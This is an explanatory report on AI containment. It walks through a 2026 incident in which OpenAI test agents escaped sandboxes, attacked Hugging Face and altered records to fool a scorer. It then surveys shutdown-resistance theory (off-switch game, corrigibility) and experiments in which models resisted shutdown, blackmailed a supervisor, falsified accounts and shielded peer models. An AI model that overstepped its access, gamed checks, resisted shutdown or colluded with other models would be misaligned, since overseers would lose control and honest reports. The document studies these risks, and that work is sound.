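The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not read all this themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm it. Hugging Face, the company under attack, had the same problem. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers.

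### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks may have been impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents also altered parts of some of their own records, but wherever they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer rather than hide from people.

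The table shows what the agents did and what people noticed. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a message for other agents | No recorded response |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw this and some use of the message board |
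| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator's rights over a shared internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents made the service crash | OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | No recorded response |
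| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings |
| 13 July | The last recorded action against Hugging Face took place | Hugging Face's security team cut off network access |
| 16–17 July | Agents were targeting OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
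| 19 July | Agents gained administrator's control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | No new attack recorded | OpenAI identified its agents as the source, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring at OpenAI. That criticism is fair for July, when nothing alerted the researchers running the test. But the company had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points to a later sign, the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced that alert to agents using the message board and let the test continue. A test that asks agents to attack software is bound to produce suspicious activity,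 which may have made the alert easy to explain away. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

One OpenAI team saw the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the crash as a security breach, stopped the activity, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet a day later.

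Speed mattered much more once the agents were inside Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they went from a first foothold to administrator's control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. This happened on a weekend. In an early statement, Hugging Face credited AI-assisted detection with connecting the warning signals. The company later gave a more detailed account, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In that account, several security tools produced warnings, but nothing combined them or raised their priority during the attack. The two accounts can both be true if the warnings were connected late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

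Hugging Face's defences stopped the attack, but it had already weakened. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. The remaining agents had also found little that helped them fool the scorer. It is hard to know how long the defences would have taken to stop an attack that was still growing.

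The stop at Hugging Face did not affect the agents' own computers, and agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal systems for six more days. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Later reports show that the 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and that nobody connected it with Hugging Face at the time. OpenAI made the connection the next day, when it found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the intrusion into its own systems.

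OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models by 23 July, but it found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

Published accounts give different lengths for the attack because they measure different periods. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken over four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (UTC). This period includes the agents' escape from OpenAI and their preparations elsewhere. Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. The Decoder assigns all 17,600 actions to those two and a half days, but the daily totals that noze reproduces put about 4,900 of them on 9 and 10 July, before the agents were inside the production systems, and about 12,700 from 11 July onwards.

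The time OpenAI took to recognise its own agents also depends on the starting point. It took almost ten weeks from the first message between agents in May, nine days from the break-in, and seven days from the end of the attack. Perez's figure of four days appears to count from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July.

### What better monitoring might have changed

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working notes in which it reasons about a task, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the claim comes from the company responsible, which had since used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors. The events of 27 June had also shown that an alert is only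 the first step in stopping a system.

OpenAI has therefore also changed how staff decide whether to stop an activity. In June, an alert led to a stop only if someone judged that one was necessary. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, so the activity could continue for about an hour after detection, plus the time the pause takes to work. On 11 July, the busiest day of the attack, the agents carried out an average of about 320 recorded actions an hour. An hour's delay would still have let them do some damage, but it is short compared with the 13 hours they took to gain wide control.

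This kind of monitoring works only while a model's notes show what it is doing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

Another approach is to make the agent wait. Before the agent in OpenAI's coding product takes an action that needs special permission, a second model can review the action and either block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Reviewing actions first avoids the delay in intervening for any action the reviewer catches, but it slows the agent down and misses dangerous actions that the reviewer misjudges.

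OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if the staff on call do not answer an alert quickly, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Such a system would work like CME's circuit breaker, except that an AI model's judgement would trigger it instead of a measured limit. If the model is too sensitive, it will interrupt a lot of harmless work, and staff may be tempted to make it less sensitive or turn it off.

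## Why a goal-directed system might resist being stopped

Knight Capital's software did nothing to keep itself running, yet it traded for 45 minutes because people were slow to stop it. A system that worked against being stopped would make such delays much longer. Researchers call this behaviour shutdown resistance, and they had a theoretical reason to expect it well before any machine could do it. That reason rests on a few assumptions about how a system chooses its actions, none of which involve malice or fear. Most proposed remedies involve changing one of these assumptions.

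### The argument, premise by premise

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, including staying switched on. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes this line at the start of a proposal for avoiding the problem.

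Applied to the accounting firm's agent, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent pursues a goal. It chooses actions according to how well they clear the drive of duplicates.
2. Stopping the agent would leave the goal unfinished.
3. The agent can foresee this, perhaps because it has read an email in which the office manager plans to end the process at nine.
4. The agent can do something about it. With an administrator's password, it could start a second copy of the harness.
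5. Nothing else in the agent's goal outweighs doing so.

If all five premises hold, the agent will interfere with the stop for the same reason it would work around a full disk. Many systems fail at least one premise. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. People can switch MuZero off whatever its goal is, because it has no information about being switched off and no means of preventing it. An agent that reads email and runs commands is much closer to meeting the third and fourth premises.

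Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, has argued that machines do not need a survival drive and will not have one unless somebody builds it in. The instrumental argument does not require machines to have the instincts evolution gave animals. A machine indifferent to its own survival would still avoid being switched off if that would leave its task undone. LeCun's point is stronger as an objection to the fifth premise, since designers could give a machine a goal that favours obeying an order to stop. The proposals below are attempts to answer the harder question of whether designers can do this reliably.

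Several philosophers doubt that most goals favour self-preservation. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system may have many goals at once. If the accounting agent gives weight both to clearing duplicates and to doing what the office manager asks, staying on after she tells it to stop helps with the first goal and harms the second. Whether it stops then depends on the weights, which we cannot infer from the instrumental argument.

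In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to fill this gap with a theorem. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the system's behaviour in training. Under that assumption, every goal that favours shutdown in a new situation has an equally likely counterpart, with two rewards swapped, that favours some state the system can keep returning to. The more such states there are, the less likely the system is to choose shutdown. Thorstad objects that training does carry over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because it has never encountered one. This is a convincing criticism of the theorem's assumption, but it leaves open how well obedience in particular carries over.

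Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that machines will resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That claim needs much stronger premises, because such a catastrophe would also ruin most goals. Thorstad does not expect critics to dispute that some future systems will resist in some situations unless developers intervene. Even this weaker claim matters to a firm whose agent is deleting its contracts. Designers therefore have to deal with the incentive that the instrumental argument describes, but the argument cannot establish how often systems will act on it.

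The first premise is also open to doubt, because a language model may not have a stable goal. Conitzer notes that a prompt's instructions are only one influence on the model's output, alongside its training and any higher-level instructions. The same model might persist with a task in one run and abandon it in the next. Thornley replies to such doubts that the machine need not literally want anything, as long as it acts as if it did. An agent's harness also keeps returning the model to the same task, so even a goal that lasts one evening may last long enough for a shutdown to interfere with it. Unstable goals make resistance harder to predict. They also make the remedies less dependable, because most remedies assume that a system will consistently pursue whatever objective its designers give it.

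### The off-switch game

One remedy is to make the machine unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to serve a person's preferences, which it does not fully know. When considering an action, the robot can act without asking the person, or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is assigned a value of zero.

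Call the action's value to the person *U*. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Writing E for the average over everything the robot considers possible, weighted by probability, the three options are worth:

- acting at once: E[*U*]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(*U*, 0)]

The larger of *U* and 0 is never less than either, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. An order to stop is then useful because it shows that the action would have done harm.

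Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting for approval from a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she blocks the action when it would be bad. If she wrongly blocks one in ten good actions and allows one in ten bad ones, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7.

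| What the robot believes | How often the judge errs | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | Never | 1 | 7 |
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | One time in ten | 1 | 5.7 |
| Certain of +10 | One time in ten | 10 | 9 |

In the last row, the robot does better by bypassing her because, from its point of view, she can only make mistakes. With the same payoffs and the same judge, acting at once is already the better choice when the robot is more than about 95 per cent sure that the action is good. If it were 70 per cent sure, as it was originally, she would have to be wrong more than about 46 per cent of the time for the robot to do better without her.

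Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here *s* measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty increases the robot's incentive to wait for her, while frequent overruling reduces it, especially when the robot expects the stakes to be high. If her decisions are unrelated to the action's value, *s* is zero and the robot has no positive incentive to wait.

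A robot is sometimes right to bypass a person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that can dismiss a toddler's judgement can also wrongly dismiss an adult's. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve this, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between too much certainty, which gives the robot less incentive to accept a stop from someone it considers irrational, and too much uncertainty, which makes it keep asking.

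The result also depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine with information the person lacks may have an incentive to disable its switch even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose the accounting agent has checked a backup that the office manager cannot see. She might reasonably order a stop on the evidence she has, while the agent calculates that continuing would serve her better. The paper also finds that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the problem worse. In the original game, the person's decision was the robot's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

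The most serious weakness is that the robot must be uncertain about the right things. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that errors in the robot's starting beliefs or its reward can remove the incentive to obey, and concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". In an earlier example, programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It starts to investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. The machine is uncertain about the facts but not about the goal, so when the programmers try to switch it off, their protest gives it no reason to stop drugging people.

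A 2017 analysis by Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that a machine that understood people's preferences well could also serve them better by disobeying a mistaken order. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result as a trade-off between obedience and the value people get. Disobedience may be welcome when the machine does know better, but people most need an off switch when the machine seems to know better and doesn't.

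### Corrigibility

The opiates example comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which starts from a machine whose goal is fixed and possibly wrong. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent or cause them. *Corrigibility* looks for a utility function (a scoring rule) that would give a machine five properties. The machine should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent the press, not try to cause the press, build only systems that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

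A simple approach is to give the machine points for shutting down when its shutdown button is pressed, but it is hard to choose how many. Suppose uninterrupted work is worth 10 points and there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button. The machine can either talk them out of it, cutting the chance to 10 per cent, or provoke them, raising it to 90 per cent. Either effort lowers the value of its work to 9 points.

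| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Talk them out of it | Provoke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | **15.3** |

A machine could be given points for being switched off. It would manipulate people into leaving it on if the points were too few, or into switching it off if they were too many, possibly by doing something alarming. It would leave the off switch alone if the points matched the value of its work, but that value changes as the machine runs. If it won a lottery, for instance, it could suddenly achieve much more by staying on.

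Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a correction called utility indifference. Whenever someone presses the button, the machine receives compensation equal to what it would have expected to achieve otherwise. Both outcomes are then worth the same to the machine, so it has no reason to give up even a little to change the chance of a press. The method meets several of the five requirements but has two serious flaws.

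A system that is compensated for any loss from being shut down may still leave other machines running. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take slightly longer. The system gains nothing from the extra work, because the compensation would make up for any loss in a shutdown, so it skips that work. When someone presses the button, the system stops but the machinery keeps running. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this by distinguishing the system's decision to obey from whether the system and everything it has set running have actually shut down.

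The other flaw is that a machine can have a reason to get itself shut down when it is unlucky. For example, a machine that will score 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails expects 5 if it simply watches. If it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected score without a press is then 10, and the compensation after a press is also 10. The machine therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button could cancel the bad result. A machine that could not reach its button might instead commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

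Soares and colleagues concluded that no known rule met all five requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later proved, more generally, that no single reward that a machine adds up over time and maximises can satisfy all five across a broad class of environments, including ones where the machine can tamper with its own reward. The proof does not show that every such machine will resist being stopped in every environment, and it leaves room for designs that do not reduce everything to one score.

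A narrower problem arises while a machine is still learning. If people keep interrupting a cleaning robot in a particular corridor, it may learn that it gets less reward there and begin to avoid the corridor, or it may learn to disable the button that stops it. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong studied how to prevent this. According to their abstract, reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), some learning methods are already safe in this respect and others need only a small change.

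Whether interruptions affect what a robot learns depends on its learning method. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whatever actually happens next, so an interruption does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the action that actually follows, so interruptions do affect it unless designers modify it. The proofs behind these results limit how often interruptions may occur and treat each one as a temporary change in behaviour, after which learning continues. They show how to keep interruptions from distorting what a machine learns, but they do not give a machine that already understands its off switch any reason to keep the switch working.

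### Useful agents and the shutdown button

Thornley proved three theorems about this difficulty that cover a wider class of agents than machines that maximise a score. In the basic situation, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press, given fairly modest conditions such as consistent preferences and planning at least one step ahead.

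An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would be safe, but the second theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely be indifferent. For example, an agent that searches for facts might have a short run or a long one and find between zero and five facts in either. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it regards a short run with three facts as exactly as good as a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to a short run with three. Each short run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

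The third theorem says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere with the button. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for more later, so it may interfere even when doing so takes a lot of time and effort. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 at this one will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101.

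Each theorem applies only to agents that meet all its conditions, so Thornley looks for a solution by considering which conditions an agent could violate. One candidate is to train agents to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that developers could verify the result. An agent trained not to block a person's path to the button might still hide its behaviour, mislead people or create a copy that ignores the button. Even a general aversion to interference might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

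Thorstad thinks Thornley's argument overlooks the effect of asking an agent to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting in the street may still drop it on command. In Thornley's basic model, nobody asks the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the shutdown button. A request would give the agent evidence that carrying on might be harmful, and an agent that cared about people's wishes would have a further reason to comply. This is a fair criticism of using Thornley's theorems to predict what well-trained agents will do. It is less reassuring about poorly trained agents, because it assumes that training has already taught them to respect people's requests enough.

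Thornley proposes dropping the condition that an agent can always compare two options. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. It would try to find as many facts as possible in whatever time it had, without trying to get more time. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 with agents that moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for collecting coins within a given time and for showing no preference about how long they ran.

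Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent has two steps left and can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent will press it if the extra steps let it collect more coins. The new kind of agent chooses more or less at random, however many coins it could gain. This is a real loss if the user wanted the agent to continue. But an agent that will extend its run for enough coins will also delay a shutdown to get them. To get only the useful behaviour, developers would have to teach the agent which extensions people allow, which brings back the problem of training it to respect people's wishes.

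### Giving the order strict priority

Another way to secure obedience is to make it more important than anything else the machine does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a large bonus for obeying may not be enough, because enough completed tasks will be worth more than any fixed bonus. Suppose a machine gets 100 points for obeying a shutdown order and 30 for each task it completes. If disobeying lets it finish three more tasks, it gains 90 points, so obeying is still better. If disobeying lets it finish four more, it gains 120 points, so it resists.

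An infinite bonus makes every way of obeying worth infinity, so the machine cannot distinguish a good way of doing its work from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose that the machine rank its options first by compliance with the person's instruction about shutdown, and consider its tasks only to choose among options that comply equally. When the instruction is to keep running, the same rule stops the machine from switching itself off.

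This result assumes that the value of obeying does not depend on the task, and that the total value of further tasks has no limit. If that total had a known limit, a finite bonus for obeying that exceeded it would also work. The machine must also take account of what the person currently wants. If its training examples leave that out, it learns whichever choice was more common in them, and will tend either to avoid shutdown or to seek it.

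Strict priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee, because any drive could cause a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown is an easier case, because the order is clear and engineers can prepare a safe state for the system to fall back on, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may have no safe state to fall back on.

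Obeying an order that has already arrived is also simpler than making sure future orders will work. Soares and colleagues warned that a machine told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If strict priority covered only the present order, the machine might neglect to keep its shutdown button working. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build their priority ordering into a real system.

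### A system that aims to switch itself off

Conitzer's proposal reverses the instrumental argument by making shutdown the machine's main goal. Its ordinary work is a secondary goal, which it pursues if it cannot shut down. The idea has predecessors, including Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024).

The machine would run inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as its designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak enough that a machine with any worrying ability could escape it and reach a simple button that shuts the machine down. For example, designers might tell the machine about a website that ends its run as soon as it visits. If it gained unrestricted internet access, it would visit the site and switch itself off. A less capable machine would be unable to escape and would carry on with its work. The machine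 has reason to trigger this tripwire, unlike ordinary ones, which can fail because a machine has reason to avoid them.

For this to guarantee safety, Conitzer lists four assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities includes enough ability to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system that can escape but is not yet dangerous before they build a stronger one.
- That system does escape and press the button immediately.
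- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

All four could fail. Designers may not think of every dangerous ability, and a new model may improve so much that it skips the intermediate stage. Developers under commercial pressure may respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, until the machine can do damage before it can reach the button. Success could also cause trouble, because people might come to depend on a machine that had worked for years, then lose it without warning if it found a way to switch itself off.

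A machine whose goal is to be shut down might threaten people until they do it. Soares and colleagues raised this worry about giving a machine too many points for being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem. For example, they could offer the machine access to its shutdown button in exchange for completing its tasks, so that useful work becomes its best route to shutdown.

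Even then, training might not produce the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It could keep collecting rewards for those steps indefinitely, which would give it a reason to stay on. Conitzer raises a similar concern about language models. A model told to shut down, and to work on a task only if shutdown fails, might finish the task first if its training has taught it always to complete every objective.

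## What experiments on shutdown resistance have found

The instrumental argument gives a reason to expect shutdown resistance but no estimate of how common it is. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure it by giving language models a task and then announcing or ordering a shutdown. The resistance rates they report range from zero to nearly 100 per cent, partly because they counted different things. Some researchers counted a model as resisting only if it got around the shutdown mechanism, while others counted any model that kept working after a request to stop, or that picked the answer in which it survived.

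### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment is reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. They ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models to test whether a model would accept being shut down before it had finished its work. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model still managed to answer further problems.

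Thorstad, who reviewed the experiment in detail, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Other models resisted much less often. Thorstad does not find these rates very surprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

The more informative trials added an instruction to accept a shutdown. GPT-5 then stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2 per cent of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when they told the model that this instruction took priority over all others. At that rate, a firm that stopped its agent every evening would expect about seven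 failures a year.

Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. The system prompt is also where a firm would naturally put a rule about shutdown. The highest rate of resistance in any condition was 97 per cent.

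### Conflicting instructions or self-preservation

Researchers at Google DeepMind built their own version of the test and proposed a simpler explanation than a drive to survive: the model was told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with the shutdown, its written reasoning was about completing its main task, or at least keeping the answers it already had.

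Given a plain warning to comply with any shutdown, the model complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. In some runs it did nothing, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown, so the team explained what it had to do to comply. They also stated that shutdown took priority. With these changes, compliance rose to 100 per cent. The same wording worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. As Thorstad notes, resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, a condition in which a survival instinct should have been strongest.

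In another variation, the order to shut down came after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is good evidence against a survival instinct in these models, because a model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist then as before. The result is consistent with the instrumental argument, which predicts that a model will comply once stopping no longer leaves its goal unfinished.

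The dispute is mostly about how to interpret the effect of clear instructions. The DeepMind team thinks that behaviour this sensitive to wording indicates confusion, and that the danger it points to is an accident caused by ambiguous orders. Someone persuaded by the instrumental argument can reply that the models did work out that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but gave more weight to an explicit order to allow it. If so, the clear instruction prevented only the form of interference it forbade, and an agent with a longer task might find others.

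Both readings fit the data, but they have different implications for later systems. If models continue to follow plainly worded priorities, operators have a simple remedy that much of the theory did not predict. But such instructions may become less effective if training for longer tasks makes models more likely to persist until they finish.

Some resistance also remained unexplained. The DeepMind team tested three models, but not Grok 4, the most persistent model in Palisade's trials with clarified instructions. The team found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than the team's version, and did not claim that its version would work in other settings. Operators therefore cannot know whether a sensible shutdown instruction will work unless they test it.

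Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single task in which nothing harmful could happen, so it provides little evidence about whether models would resist a shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe. This limitation matters less for predicting how agents doing ordinary jobs would respond to shutdown.

### Threats, forced choices and ordinary work

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025) tested whether models would harm people to avoid being shut down. The model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models could let an executive die by cancelling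 an emergency alert.

Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that Anthropic tested 16 models and had seen no such behaviour in the actual use of Claude. In the blackmail scenario, a small set of emails contained both a threat to the model and a secret it could use against the person responsible. A blackmail rate of 96 per cent shows that the model was capable of blackmail and that its training did not prevent it in that situation. It does not show how often an agent with an ordinary inbox would do the same.

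Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more situations in *Survive at All Costs*. Their benchmark, SurvivalBench, has 1,000 invented cases in which an AI system must choose between a lawful action that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that preserves it. They tested 20 models on every case three times. Each model had to write a "superficial thought" for the user and a hidden "inner thought" to guide its actions, and choose an action in each.

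The public and hidden answers often differed widely. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. The figures for Grok 4 were 2.7 and 68.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the harmful option in 2.9 per cent of its hidden answers but refused to choose in about a third of cases.

The hidden answers probably do not reveal what these models would do. Asking for one answer to show people and another to conceal from them invites the model to write two different answers, as a novelist would for a deceitful character. One version of Qwen3 reversed the pattern, choosing harm in 25.3 per cent of its public answers and 1.3 per cent of its hidden ones.

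A smaller experiment by Lu and colleagues is more persuasive because the models had to do a job. Each of four models acted as a company's financial manager for five years of accounts, in five separate runs. The researchers told the models that consecutive losses would get them dismissed and that there might be nobody fully monitoring them. All four reported the two profitable years correctly in every run. By the last of three loss-making years, three of the models reported a false profit in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. The models could clearly do the accounts, so incompetence does not explain the false figures. However, 20 runs are too few to give a precise rate.

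The rates are lower when agents are under less pressure. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do harm when nobody has asked them to and nothing has malfunctioned. Their benchmark, IMPRESS, gives an agent realistic work, a set of tools, and two ways to solve the problem, one harmless and one tempting but harmful. They tested 21 agents, using another AI model to judge the agents' behavior and people to check its verdicts.

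In the scenarios built around a motive to resist shutdown, the agents took the harmful action 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent across all motives and 26.0 per cent when the motive was to save effort by taking shortcuts. The harmful action could be deceiving someone or disclosing private data, so the 15.8 per cent is not the share of agents that refused to shut down. When the harmful action was blackmail, the agents took it in only 0.3 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models heavily against obvious crimes and resisting shutdown. If so, agents are now more likely to act harmfully to save effort than to protect themselves.

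### Protecting other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether AI models protect other models from shutdown. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish its own task should have no reason to do this. The researchers gave eight models routine office jobs, such as grading another AI agent's work or clearing files from a server. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. The model could learn from company records how well it and the other agent had worked together.

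All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, for instance by inflating its grade, and in some conditions they did so in up to 99 per cent of runs. They did so more often when the records described the other agent as cooperative. "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all," says Dawn Song, who led the research, in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

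The models also protected themselves more when another agent was present. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the researchers' own centre, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of runs with a peer present and rarely without one. The newsletter describes "peer-preservation" as a label for the behaviour that implies no consciousness or intent.

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models. Its text reports 50 runs per condition, but a table of its settings lists 100. It confirmed that models protect their peers, and that they usually do so more when the peer has been cooperative, but the size of the effect replicated less consistently. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than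 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings.

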